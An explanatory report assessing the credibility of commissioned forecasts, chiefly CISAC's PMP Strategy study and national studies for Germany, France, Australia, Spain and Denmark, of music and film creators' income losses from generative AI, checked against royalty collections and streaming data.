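# How credible are forecasts of creative workers' income loss from generative AI?

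## What the forecasts claim and what "income at risk" means

Generative AI produces text, images, music or video on request, after training on very large collections of existing work. Much of that work came from people who write, compose, draw or film for a living. Their unions and royalty organisations have responded with forecasts of how much money and how many jobs these workers will lose to the software.

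Two of these forecasts became widely known. CISAC, the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers, expects generative AI to put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of film and television creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CVL Economics estimated in *Future Unscripted* (2024) that AI would disrupt 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026.

Both are commissioned forecasts, meaning projections paid for by an organisation with a stake in the result, whether a creators' organisation or a technology company. CISAC is a federation of collecting societies, which license works for many creators at once and pay them royalties. It paid for PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024), in its own words, "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". The clients of the consulting firm CVL Economics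 included the Animation Guild, a union, and the Concept Art Association (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

The two forecasts do not mean that musicians are about to lose a quarter of their pay or that 200,000 people are about to lose their jobs, though a quick reader will take them that way.

### How creators earn

Money reaches creators in four main ways, and many people live on several of them at once.

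Clients pay some creative workers a commission fee for new work, such as a video game score, subtitles for a series or a book cover. These workers lose income before any sale if the client makes the work with software, orders less of it, or offers a lower fee for editing a machine's draft. PMP Strategy expected composers for film, television and games to lose income through fewer orders.

Staff animators, game designers and sound editors draw salaries that do not change with monthly sales, so AI affects them through headcount. A studio lays people off, or it hires fewer beginners and leaves posts empty when people go, which is harder to see from outside. CVL Economics expected entry-level positions to be affected most.

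In a licence sale, the creator sells permission to use an existing work, often many times over. Stock photographs, library music and e-books are sold this way. AI output competes with these works, often at a lower price, and some buyers switch to it. PMP Strategy expected that by 2028 AI output would make up 57% of the market for music that businesses buy for videos, shops and brands. But some people who use a nearly free AI picture would otherwise have used no picture, so photographers lose no income from them.

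The fourth source is a share of a royalty pool. A service puts a fixed share of its revenue into the pool and divides it among works according to use. Spotify allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties. If an artist accounts for 1% of a country's streams in a month, the companies that hold the artist's rights receive 1% of the recording royalties there. Economists call this the pro-rata rule, which *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defines as an artist's streams divided by total streams.

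Under that rule, AI tracks can cost musicians money even if people listen to human music as much as before. If a pool of €1 million covers 100 million streams, all of human work, adding 10 million streams of AI tracks cuts the human share to 100/110, or 91%. Musicians then lose about €90,000. Only a bigger pool, from new subscribers or higher prices, would make up for the loss.

AI-generated tracks dilute a royalty pool only if they are streamed. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of everything delivered on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Those tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically a way to collect royalties without real listeners. Deezer pays nothing on the fraud it detects. If that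 rate still holds and Deezer catches all of it, AI tracks may earn royalties on as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of streams. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so the share could be quite different on a service that promotes them.

### What the headlines mix together

**Revenue and income.** Spotify pays labels, distributors, publishers and collecting societies, and each takes its share before the artist or songwriter is paid. Under a traditional contract the label usually keeps the majority, while an artist who only pays for distribution keeps nearly everything. PMP Strategy measured music creators' revenue by what collecting societies take in, before deducting the societies' fees and the publishers' share. This money mostly concerns songwriters rather than performers. A songwriter who also teaches and plays concerts could lose 24% of these royalties but a much smaller share of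 their income. One who earns a living from background music for television could lose a far larger share.

**Jobs lost and jobs disrupted.** The CVL Economics forecast counts a job as disrupted when AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of its tasks, according to the Los Angeles Times. That definition could include a sound editor who keeps the same job and salary while software takes over the cleaning of recordings. Confusingly, CVL Economics describes the same 203,800 jobs as "disrupted" on one page and as "adversely affected" and "displaced" on the next. The forecast covers only payroll jobs, so it leaves out freelancers. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports a coincidentally similar number of actual losses, with US creative industries losing more than 200,000 jobs over the four years to 2026. That figure counts jobs lost for any reason,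 and Politano finds AI's part in the losses extremely difficult to prove.

**Loss against a baseline and loss against today.** Forecasters usually start from a no-AI baseline, which is what they assume creators would have earned if generative AI did not exist. Revenue at risk is the gap between that baseline and the forecast with AI, not a fall from today's income. If the baseline rises steeply enough, a quarter of it can be "at risk" while creators earn as much as they do now. PMP Strategy's music forecast for 2028 comes close to this. CISAC states the comparison correctly on its page about the study ("compared to a no Gen AI situation"). But in the press release that launched the study, *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), CISAC warned that creators could lose a large share of their "current income". By October 2026 Wendel was repeating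 the figure for Deezer without mentioning a baseline.

More than 71,000 artists each generated at least $10,000 on Spotify in 2024, while tens of millions of tracks drew between 1 and 1,000 streams in a year and each generated about three cents a month on average. An average loss is a poor guide to what either group would lose. The 21% average loss in PMP Strategy's film and television forecast combines a 56% loss for the translators and adapters who write subtitles and dubbing scripts with losses of 15–20% for screenwriters and directors.

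### The arithmetic behind a loss

Every forecast of this kind, and every measurement of what has happened so far, fills in some part of one accounting identity:

*human revenue with AI = no-AI baseline − (displacement rate × AI sales) + gains from creators' own use of AI*

The displacement rate is the number of human sales lost for each unit of AI sales. A rate of 1 means that every AI sale replaces a human one, and a rate of 0 means that none does. AI sales that don't replace human ones are new spending, or market expansion. The calculation only works if it values AI sales at the price the human work would have sold for, because a picture that costs a few cents to generate may replace a €300 commission. Fee cuts on the work that humans still sell should also count as losses. PMP Strategy did something similar for film and television, counting shrinking production budgets as well as outright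 replacement.

Many forecasters use a cannibalisation rate instead of the displacement rate. The cannibalisation rate is the share of human creators' baseline revenue that they assume AI output will take. It equals the displacement rate times AI sales, divided by baseline revenue.

An invented example shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Ten illustrators in a small town each earn €10,000 a year from local businesses, €100,000 in all. Without AI, growing trade would have raised the total to €120,000 in five years. With AI, the businesses also use generated pictures that would have cost €40,000 at the illustrators' prices. Six in ten of these pictures replace a human drawing, so the displacement rate is 0.6 and the illustrators lose €24,000. The other €16,000 is market expansion, mostly menus and flyers that nobody would have paid to illustrate. The illustrators also use AI to work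 faster and take on €6,000 of extra jobs. Their total revenue is 120,000 − 24,000 + 6,000 = €102,000.

A forecaster could report that outcome as a cannibalisation rate of 20% (24,000 out of 120,000), as 15% of revenue at risk (18,000 out of 120,000) or as a 2% rise on today. If consumer prices rose by 10% over the five years, the 2% rise would be a fall of about 7% after inflation. If two illustrators who drew only flyers lost the whole €24,000 and the other eight shared the gains, those eight would earn €12,750 each and the two would earn nothing.

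The result also depends heavily on the displacement rate. At 0.2 the illustrators would end up with €118,000, and at 1 with €86,000. PMP Strategy's streaming forecast implies a rate of about 0.88. PMP Strategy expected AI music to earn about €11.4 billion in 2028, of which €10 billion would replace spending on human music and €1.4 billion would be new. A royalty pool tends to push the rate towards 1, because any money that AI tracks draw from it comes out of the other shares unless those tracks also bring in new revenue.

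Lost sales depend on how much of the substitute people consume as well as on the displacement rate. *Movie Piracy and Displaced Sales in Europe*, a study of unpaid film viewing in six countries, found similar displacement rates in all of them, but lost sales ranged from 2% in Germany to 11% in Spain because unpaid viewing was much more common in some countries than in others. A forecaster could therefore estimate correctly how readily AI songs replace human ones and still get the income loss badly wrong by misjudging how many AI songs people will play.

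The identity leaves out payments to creators for training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which AI companies share their sales revenue with the creators whose work trained the software. In the model, creators who have lost their customers still earn from supplying training data, and they can end up better off as the AI improves and takes more of their sales. Where such payments exist, they have to be added to the identity as a gain. The CISAC forecast includes none, because it assumes that the law stays as it is and AI companies keep using the works without paying.

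### How forecasters and researchers fill in the numbers

Forecasters rely on three main methods. In one, they split creators' revenue into segments, project each segment forward without AI, and then apply a cannibalisation rate, which is the share of that revenue experts expect AI output to take. PMP Strategy drew its rates from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and other industry experts.

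An exposure index scores an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Researchers build it by breaking the occupation into tasks and rating each one. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that these scores measure whether automation is technically feasible, but not how likely or how fast anyone is to adopt it.

Stakeholder surveys question either creators, about what they have lost or expect to lose, or the managers who hire them. CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023 and combined their expectations with exposure scores to produce its jobs estimate.

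Estimates of losses that have already happened also lack a baseline, since nobody can observe the last few years without AI. Many researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose advertised jobs on a freelance website fell by 30% in two years for copywriters and by 10% for wedding photographers. The 10% is an estimate of what would have happened to the copywriters anyway, and the remaining 20 percentage points are the estimated effect of AI. This assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without AI and that AI did not affect the photographers. Real data rarely offer so clean a comparison. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares self-published fiction released on Amazon in 2023 and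 2025, using only books in which no AI text was detected. Revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres but rose by 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text arrived last in that genre and was least common there. We would expect this pattern if AI-written books were taking sales from other authors, but the paper calls its evidence observational, and a fashion for fantasy novels would produce the same gap.

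## The CISAC forecast for music and film royalties to 2028

PMP Strategy's forecast for CISAC contains no measured losses. The consultants did their interviews between July and September 2024, when Suno, a service that turns a written request into a finished song, had 12 million users and there was little to measure. The study's appendix includes most of the calculation based on the interviews, so anyone can redo that part.

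### Where the percentages came from

The consultants first listed possible uses of generative AI, nine in music and eight in film and television. They charted each use by how likely buyers were to adopt it and how much it would cost creators. Four uses in music stood out: songs that people generate for fun, tracks for streaming playlists, background music for videos and shops, and main themes for films and games. In all four, software makes the complete track. They left out tools that help a musician find a melody or master a recording, because the result may still count as a human work.

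For the no-AI baseline, PMP Strategy took the royalties that CISAC's member societies collected in 2023 and projected them forward using past growth and market trends. It then chose a cannibalisation rate for each source of royalties, but it gives no formula for deriving a rate such as 30% from interviews or workshops.

The study's interview list has 54 entries, 24 of them for collecting societies, from GEMA in Germany to JASRAC in Japan. Most of the others are for technology firms, trade associations, publishers and public bodies. Deezer and YouTube are the only streaming services on the list, and neither Suno nor its rival Udio appears. The list also has no broadcasters, game studios, advertising agencies or retail chains, although their choices decide how much background music composers sell. PMP Strategy describes the study's assumptions as "built and validated with CMOs [collecting societies]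 and CISAC team".

The rates could still be right, because collecting societies know better than anyone how much of a composer's income comes from television jingles and how much from concerts. But they know less about how fast a supermarket will change its music supplier, and their members gain if legislators are alarmed by the threat.

### The music calculation

PMP Strategy expected music collections to grow by about 6% a year without AI, from €11.8bn in 2023 to €15.8bn in 2028. It then applied these rates:

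| Source of royalties | Collected in 2023 (€bn) | 2028 baseline (€bn) | Cannibalisation rate | Loss in 2028 (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital (streaming, social media, games) | 4.5 | 6.9 | 30% | 2.0 |
| TV and radio | 3.4 | 3.5 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Live and background music | 3.1 | 4.2 | 21% | 0.8 |
| CD and video | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21% | 0.1 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total | 11.8 | 15.8 | 24% | 3.8 |

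(PMP Strategy rounded the rows, so they don't add up exactly.)

Each rate is an average over smaller segments, and PMP Strategy published only the averages. But it expected concert music to remain almost entirely human, so nearly all of the 21% loss in live and background music must come from shops, bars and restaurants, where the rate must be far higher.

The digital row also combines very different loss rates. Without AI, songwriters and their publishers would receive 8.2% of a music streaming market of about €55bn, or €4.5bn. PMP Strategy put the loss on streaming at €0.9bn, or a fifth. That leaves a loss of more than €1bn on the other €2.4bn of digital royalties, which come from social media, video streaming and games, for an implied rate of close to half.

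Songs on Spotify and its competitors account for less than a quarter of the €3.8bn. Most of the forecast is about background music, such as the music under a TikTok clip or a television documentary. Public debate about AI and music mostly concerns streaming, and so does most of the data.

### What the 24% depends on

The calculation is linear, so halving every cannibalisation rate would halve the loss to €1.9bn, or 12%, and creators would collect €13.9bn in 2028. Raising every rate by half would increase the loss to 36%, and they would collect about €10.1bn. Halving the digital rate alone would reduce the forecast loss from 24% to under 18%. PMP Strategy published no range for any rate, so readers can't tell whether workshop participants agreed on 30% or settled on it as the midpoint between 10% and 50%.

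The assumed growth in collections without AI hardly affects the percentage loss, but it determines whether creators end up with less than they had in 2023. After the forecast loss, €12.0bn of the €15.8bn would remain, slightly more than the €11.8bn of 2023. If prices rise by 2% a year, its purchasing power would be about 8% lower. If collections without AI grew by 4% a year instead of 6%, the same 24% loss would leave about €10.9bn, less than in 2023 even before inflation.

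The baseline also holds the songwriters' share of streaming revenue at 8.2% until 2028. In the United States, a legal proceeding sets much of that share, and the rates for 2028 to 2032 are now in dispute. Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google have filed proposals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay songwriters* (2026). Songwriters' income could therefore change in 2028, the last year of the forecast, for reasons unrelated to AI.

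PMP Strategy counted only money that passes through collecting societies, so its music forecast leaves out the fees game studios pay composers for new scores. Including them would raise the forecast loss, because the consultants expected studios to order fewer scores. They also left out anything that would lower the loss. The study's introduction mentions "revenue opportunity" for creators, but the music calculation does not account for songwriters who use AI to write more or work faster.

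### The royalty pool and the displacement rate

The displacement rate of 0.88 in the streaming forecast is a weighted average of two assumptions, not a finding from a study of how listeners behave. The consultants assumed that all the money AI tracks earn on existing services such as Spotify, about €10bn in 2028, is taken from human music, a rate of 1. They assumed that all the money people spend on new AI music services, about €1.4bn, is extra, a rate of 0.

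The royalty pool is a good argument for a displacement rate of 1 on the existing services, because AI streams shrink everyone else's share even if human musicians keep all their listeners. In an ordinary market, this extra consumption would not reduce competitors' income. Displacement rates from piracy studies are therefore a poor guide here, because a pirated copy draws no money from a pool.

The argument holds only if AI tracks earn as much per stream as human ones and bring in no new money. If generated playlists kept subscribers who would otherwise cancel, the pool would be bigger and the rate would be below 1. A service might also make its own AI tracks. One technology company told PMP Strategy that streaming services could raise their margins considerably by filling playlists with tracks that cost them no royalties. The money would then go to the service instead of to people who upload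 AI songs, and songwriters could lose just as much.

The rate of 0 for new services is probably too low, because anyone who cancels Spotify to pay for Suno takes money out of the royalty pool. PMP Strategy arrived at its €1.4bn by assuming four services with 60 million users each, a tenth of whom pay €60 a year.

Outside music streaming, where three-quarters of the forecast loss arises, the pool argument is much weaker. A café typically pays a flat fee to play any music the collecting society represents. The fee stays the same if the owner replaces half of the playlist with generated tracks, but the society loses the whole fee if the owner replaces all of it. A cannibalisation rate for background music is therefore largely a guess at how many businesses will give up human music altogether.

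### Music collections in 2024 and 2025

CISAC has published results for two of the forecast's five years. Music collections reached €12.59bn in 2024, up 7.2%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. PMP Strategy's no-AI baseline for that year was €12.4bn.

In *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (2026), Schlinger reports that collections for all kinds of work rose by 11.3% in 2025 to about €15.5bn. The 2025 figures need a correction because about 52% of that growth, or €0.8bn, came from one new member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), which collects royalties for songwriters from US streaming and download services. American songwriters already received this money before 2025, but CISAC had not counted it. As a rough check, The MLC had processed over $4bn in its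 60 distributions up to March 2026, which is about $0.8bn a year over five years.

According to Schlinger, TV and radio royalties were €3.31bn, or 23.6% of music collections, so total music collections were about €14.0bn. Excluding The MLC's €0.8bn, the total was roughly €13.2bn, in line with PMP Strategy's no-AI baseline of €13.2bn for 2025.

The more useful comparison is with what PMP Strategy expected for 2025 *with* AI. It didn't publish that total, but it did forecast creators' share of the streaming market for each year: 8.0% in 2024, 7.5% in 2025, 7.2% in 2026, 6.8% in 2027 and 6.4% in 2028, instead of staying at 8.2%. If the other royalties follow the same curve towards the 24% loss, the yearly losses add up to €10bn, which is exactly the five-year loss that PMP Strategy published. The curve is therefore probably close to the one in its model.

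| Year | No-AI baseline (€bn) | Implied forecast with AI (€bn) | Actual collections (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| 2025 | 13.2 | 12.0 | about 13.2, without The MLC |
| 2026 | 14.0 | 12.1 | |
| 2027 | 14.9 | 12.1 | |
| 2028 | 15.8 | 12.0 | |

On this reading, PMP Strategy expected AI to stop the growth of music royalties almost immediately and hold them near €12bn for five years. By 2025, collections were about €1.2bn higher, and they would have to fall by 9% to match the 2028 forecast.

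The breakdown by source doesn't fit the forecast well either. PMP Strategy gave digital royalties the highest cannibalisation rate, but digital collections, excluding The MLC's money, grew by about 12% in 2025, compared with 9% a year in the baseline. Live and background royalties rose by 7.7%, close to the baseline's 7%. Only TV and radio royalties did worse than the baseline, falling by about 3% instead of rising by about 1%. Cheap generated music for television may have contributed to this. But TV and radio royalties had already been shrinking by about 2% a year between 2022 and 2024, and audiences began leaving broadcast television long before AI music existed.

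Other measures of music revenue also rose in 2025, and The MLC's entry into CISAC's data affects none of them. Creative Industries News reported that PRS for Music, the British society, collected £1.24bn, up 7.7%. Collections at ASCAP, a large American society, grew by 6%, according to Music Week's *ASCAP revenue collections up 6% in 2025*. Revenue from recordings, which pays labels and performers, rose by 6.4% to $31.7bn, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). The research firm MIDiA estimates that music publishers' revenue grew by almost 10%, as Schlinger (2026) reports in *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*.

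All this is weak evidence about 2028. About 85% of the loss in the forecast falls in 2026 and later, so a loss that starts two years late could still become large. Societies record royalties when the money comes in, often months after someone played the music, so part of the 2025 total reflects listening in 2024. The subtraction for The MLC is approximate. The euro rose against the dollar in 2025, which made American royalties look smaller in CISAC's accounts and could hide some growth.

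The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what collections would have been without AI. AI may have reduced royalties that would otherwise have grown quickly. But for a 9% loss to be hidden this way, collections without AI would have had to grow by about 11% a year since 2023, nearly twice as fast as PMP Strategy assumed, which seems unlikely. The results so far are stronger evidence against the forecast's timing than against its 2028 figure.

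The same problem could later make AI's effect look larger than it is. PMP Strategy projected that the streaming market would grow by about 10% a year from 2025 to 2028. In the United States, streaming revenue from recordings grew by only 4.7% in the first half of 2026, according to dod Magazine (2026), in *Industria Musical*. If growth slows in the rest of the world too, collections will fall short of the baseline in 2028, and some of the shortfall caused by a maturing market will look like the effect of AI.

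### AI tracks on streaming services

Streaming data test the forecast more directly, because some services count AI tracks. PMP Strategy expected AI music to take about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and about 20% in 2028. On Deezer, AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams, even before the company removes fraudulent streams. A 3% share would have to grow more than sixfold in two years to reach 20%.

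The supply of AI music has grown much faster than the audience for it. PMP Strategy counted streaming services receiving about 143,000 new tracks of every kind a day in 2024. Two years later, Deezer alone was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. Almost 40% of the music released in July 2026 used AI, according to a study covered in Euronews' *La IA ya está detrás de casi el 40% de la nueva música publicada* (2026). That share could include songs in which a musician used AI for only one part, whereas Deezer counts only fully generated tracks.

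Neither number is much evidence about income, since tracks that nobody plays take nothing from a royalty pool. Listeners also play a lot of older music, so AI tracks could make up half of new releases and still be a small share of what people hear.

The 20% in the forecast depends mainly on what PMP Strategy called passive listening. It counted 41 mood playlists, such as "Morning Coffee", among the 100 most-followed playlists on Spotify. People who put on a playlist like this don't choose the songs and may not notice who made them. If mood music were 40% of the market and AI took half of it, AI would have its 20% without replacing a single hit. (That split is an illustration, as PMP Strategy published only the average.)

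But a person or a recommendation system at the streaming service has to put the AI tracks into the playlist, so the forecast is largely a prediction of what a few companies will decide. Deezer has chosen not to recommend AI tracks, but another service could recommend them to save on royalties.

Companies can also change what AI tracks earn. In December 2026, the music news site Lockgroove reported that Suno was backing a YouTube cut in payouts for AI music. PMP Strategy based its forecast on 2024 payment rules.

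A change in these rules can matter as much to human musicians' income as a change in listening. Suppose AI tracks draw 20% of the streams in a month when the royalty pool is €1 million. If every stream earns the same, human musicians receive €800,000. If an AI stream counts for half, they receive 80/90 of the pool, or about €889,000. If AI streams count for nothing and the pool stays the same size, human musicians receive all of it, and the displacement rate is 0. If the service keeps the AI tracks' share for itself, human musicians again receive €800,000, so a rule against paying for AI music helps them only if the money stays in the pool.

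None of the streaming data covers the larger part of the forecast, which concerns music for social media, television, games and shops. PMP Strategy expected the heaviest losses in background music, where they would also be hardest to see. CISAC publishes live and background royalties as one total, so a rise in concert royalties can hide a fall in royalties from cafés that switch to generated music.

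### Film and television

PMP Strategy used a different calculation for film and television. Collecting societies handle only a small part of what directors, screenwriters and translators earn, so the firm also included the upfront fees that producers pay these workers.

| Income | 2028 baseline | Cannibalisation rate | Loss in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers' fees to directors and screenwriters | 4–5% of €229bn in production budgets for each group | 15% for directors, 20% for screenwriters | €3.1bn |
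| Fees to translators and adapters | €2.2bn | 56% | €1.3bn |
| Royalties through collecting societies | €0.8bn | 12% | €0.1bn |
| Total | about €22bn | 21% | €4.5bn |

Royalties make up only about 2% of the expected loss. Almost all of the 21% is a forecast about fees in private contracts, which CISAC's yearly reports can't confirm or refute. The little evidence on royalties comes from single societies. SACD, which represents French authors for stage and screen, collected less in 2025 because audiovisual income fell, according to Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026). In PMP Strategy's baseline, audiovisual royalties grow by about 3% that year. The decline could have many causes, and SACD paid its members a record amount in 2025.

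CISAC's warning about "current income" is more accurate for film and television than for music. The film baseline grows by only about 10% in five years. If creators lose 21% of the 2028 baseline, they would receive about €17.5bn that year, roughly an eighth less than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

The 56% for translators and adapters is the highest rate PMP Strategy published for any group of creators, and it depended on software improving. In 2024, a dubbing and subtitling agency told the consultants that automation was still limited to low-value work. Translators' losses are also the easiest to check, because many translators work through freelance platforms that record prices and orders.

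For directors and screenwriters, most of the expected loss comes from smaller budgets, not from films made without people. PMP Strategy expected producers to give screenwriters AI tools and pay them less. It is hard to predict how much of the saving producers would keep, because a screenwriter who finishes a draft in half the time could accept a lower fee, take on more work, or keep the old fee through a union contract. Rates of 15% and 20% are plausible guesses, but so are 5% and 40%.

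The consultants assumed a much smaller role for fully generated video than for fully generated music. They put video's 2028 share at 13% of the social media market, 8% of the market for free video with advertising (such as YouTube), 4% of television and 2% of subscription services (such as Netflix). These figures follow from the state of the technology in 2024. PMP Strategy wrote that AI services "cannot produce quality audiovisual content" yet, and an interviewee thought a two-hour film was beyond reach, though a short animated one was already feasible.

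That judgement was soon out of date. CISAC presented the study on 4 December 2024, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public within days. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates video with speech and sound. Anyone making the same forecast with today's far more capable software in mind would probably choose higher numbers.

PMP Strategy expected directors to lose about €4m of their digital royalties to generated video in 2028, and even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of the total loss of €4.5bn. The effect on fees could be much larger, because directors and screenwriters would lose whole contracts, not just part of a fee, if services began to replace commissioned programmes with generated ones. Adding ten percentage points to the loss rates for both groups would add nearly €2bn to the total and raise the headline figure from 21% to about 28%.

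Still, better software doesn't guarantee an audience. Deezer receives huge numbers of AI songs, but few people play them. Subscription video may be even harder to enter, because services like Netflix choose every title and don't accept uploads from viewers. The 2% figure would prove too low if those services decided that generated series were cheap enough to justify the risk of losing subscribers. That would most likely start with children's cartoons and soap operas, as PMP Strategy's interviewees also thought, and the writers and directors of those shows would lose income long before the loss was visible in an industry-wide average.

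## National music forecasts and how their figures reached policymakers

Four other commissioned forecasts put music creators' losses close to CISAC's 24%. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* covers Germany and France, and Goldmedia (2024) repeated the study for Australia and New Zealand. SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) covers Spain, and HBS Economics' *The Economic Impact of Generative AI on the Danish Music Industry* (2025) covers Denmark. Collecting societies paid for all four, and the Danish record companies' association helped pay for the one on Denmark.

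| Region | Who paid | Forecast loss | Where the loss rate came from | Members surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | GEMA and SACEM | 27%, or €950m in 2028 | Consultants' estimates for each source of royalties | 15,073 |
| Australia and New Zealand | APRA AMCOS | 23%, or A$227m in 2028 | The same method, with the survey as an extra input | over 4,200 |
| Spain | SGAE | 28%, or €106m in 2028 | Members' predictions of their own income | 1,257 |
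| Denmark | Koda and IFPI Denmark | 28%, or €271m in 2030 | PMP Strategy's rates for CISAC | none |

### Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand

Goldmedia, a Berlin consultancy, worked on the first of these studies between July 2023 and January 2024. It split royalties by source, such as streaming, radio and background music in shops, and estimated what share of each AI would replace by 2028. It based these estimates on 16 expert interviews, earlier research and the two societies' 2022 accounts. Its no-AI baseline assumes that royalties would keep growing at their average rate from 2017 to 2022. The €950m loss it forecast implies a baseline of about €3.5bn in 2028.

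PMP Strategy at least published an average cannibalisation rate for each source of royalties, whereas Goldmedia published only the total. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Goldmedia's 27% comes mostly from streaming or from television, or how much it would change if one estimate were wrong.

The survey made the study famous, but it probably contributed little to the 27%. About 5% of the two societies' members answered. Of those who did, 71% feared that AI could leave music creators unable to make a living, and 35% had already used AI in their work. Neither answer can be turned into a percentage of lost royalties. Goldmedia names the surveyed members as one basis for the estimate when it presents the result, but leaves them out of the method on the next page. The members were also less sure that AI was already replacing them than the headline suggests. While 26% agreed that AI music was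 increasingly replacing human music, 38% disagreed.

In the Australian study, Goldmedia describes the same method in nearly the same words, except that it lists the member survey as an input. This survey did include a question about how much of members' work AI would replace by 2028, and the average answer was about 35%, taking the midpoint of each answer band. Goldmedia also quotes an expert estimate that AI could replace 20–30% of human music within five years. Its forecast of 23% is within the experts' range and well below the members' average, so Goldmedia seems to have given the experts' estimate more weight.

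There are good reasons not to use the 35% directly. A hobbyist's answer counts as much as a film composer's, and AI may first replace the work that pays least. But Goldmedia doesn't explain how it got from these answers to 23%.

### Spain

In Spain, the loss rate did come from a survey. In December 2024, SGAE's consultants, Know Media, asked members how AI would affect their income from music over the next three years. About 26% expected a loss, 13% a gain and 30% no effect, while 31% didn't know. Those who expected a change chose a percentage band, and Know Media replaced each band with a single number, so "between 20% and 30%" became 25% and "more than 50%" became 75%.

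Know Media then averaged the answers separately for members who earn more than €7,000 a year in royalties and for everyone else. It gave the first group 85% of the weight, because that group receives 85% of the money. This produced three scenarios:

- 20%, if members who expect no effect count as a loss of zero
- 28%, if the calculation leaves those members out
- 31%, if it includes only the higher earners who expect a gain or a loss.

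Know Media chose 28%. It argued that its 11 expert interviews had ruled out no effect, so it could disregard the members who expected none. This is a weak reason to drop them, because the members were answering about their own income, and AI can affect the industry as a whole without changing a flamenco guitarist's income.

Recalculating from the published answers gives all three stated results if the "don't know" answers are left out. Counting those answers as no effect, as one passage in the study suggests, would lower the first scenario's figure to about 15%.

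The 28% also depends on few people. Only 153 respondents earned more than €7,000, and 84 of them expected a gain or a loss. Because of the 85% weight, these 84 people account for about 26 of the 28 percentage points. Around 22 of them expected to lose more than half of their income, and they account for about 17 points. The question covered all income from music, which can include concerts and teaching, but Know Media applied the result to royalties.

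SGAE expected royalties to grow from €312m in 2025 to €378m in 2028 without AI. A 28% loss would leave €272m in 2028, 13% less than in 2025. Know Media labels this scenario "zero growth", but that label fits the 20% loss scenario much better.

### Denmark

HBS Economics took its loss rates from PMP Strategy's study for CISAC rather than surveying musicians. It projected Danish revenue from recorded music to 2030, sorted it into PMP Strategy's categories and multiplied each category by the matching rate. Digital revenue of €737m at a rate of 30% gives a loss of €221m, and the other categories bring the total loss to €271m. The Danish percentage loss is higher than CISAC's mainly because digital services bring in about three-quarters of the revenue in the calculation.

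The borrowed digital rate is probably too high for Denmark. PMP Strategy's 30% is an average, and its rate for music streaming alone was about 20%. HBS Economics' digital category consists largely of music streaming and downloads, because it moved video services to television and radio. If the whole digital category lost 20%, the total loss would be about €196m, or 20% instead of 28%. A higher rate for video services would raise that total somewhat, but the whole television and radio category is worth only €148m. HBS Economics could not easily have avoided the problem, because PMP Strategy did not disclose exactly what each category contained.

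HBS Economics also applied rates for 2028 to 2030 and called this conservative because it assumed AI music would keep spreading. Its forecast is gloomier than CISAC's in that it shows Danish revenue falling after inflation, from €853m in 2024 to €695m in 2030.

### Do the forecasts confirm each other?

The organisations involved have treated the similar results as confirmation. Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, said that CISAC's study echoed APRA AMCOS's own report, and compared CISAC's figure of 24% with APRA AMCOS's 23%, according to The Music. SGAE shows its scenarios in a chart next to the CISAC and Goldmedia results. HBS Economics writes that it validated PMP Strategy's rates against Goldmedia's findings for Germany and France.

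Agreement between forecasts is informative only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. Suppose five consultants forecast how much business a bakery will lose when a supermarket opens next door. Each counts the bakery's customers on a different day, but all five use the baker's guess that a quarter of them will leave. Their forecasts will all be close to 25%, and they would agree just as closely if she had guessed 5% or 50%.

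The extra forecasts add little, as in this example with invented numbers. If the baker's guess is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and each consultant's counting adds a typical error of 3 points, one forecast is typically wrong by about 10.4 points and the average of all five by about 10.1. If the five forecasts' errors were the same size but independent, their average would be wrong by only about 4.7 points.

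The music forecasts overlap in their methods and in the organisations involved. Goldmedia used one method for two of them, and HBS Economics reused the loss rates from CISAC's study, so the five headline figures rest on three separate sets of loss rates. GEMA, SACEM, APRA AMCOS, SGAE and Koda all belong to CISAC, and GEMA was on PMP Strategy's interview list. DAMA, a Spanish society for film and television authors, also says it was among the more than 50 experts who contributed to the CISAC study.

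Goldmedia interviewed some AI companies and streaming services for the German and French study, but its interviewees for Australia and New Zealand included three academics and many songwriters and composers, according to NZ Music Commission's *AI & Music Survey Findings Reveal Potentially Devastating Impacts*. People who make music, like the collecting societies that PMP Strategy interviewed, have little reason to know how fast businesses will switch to AI.

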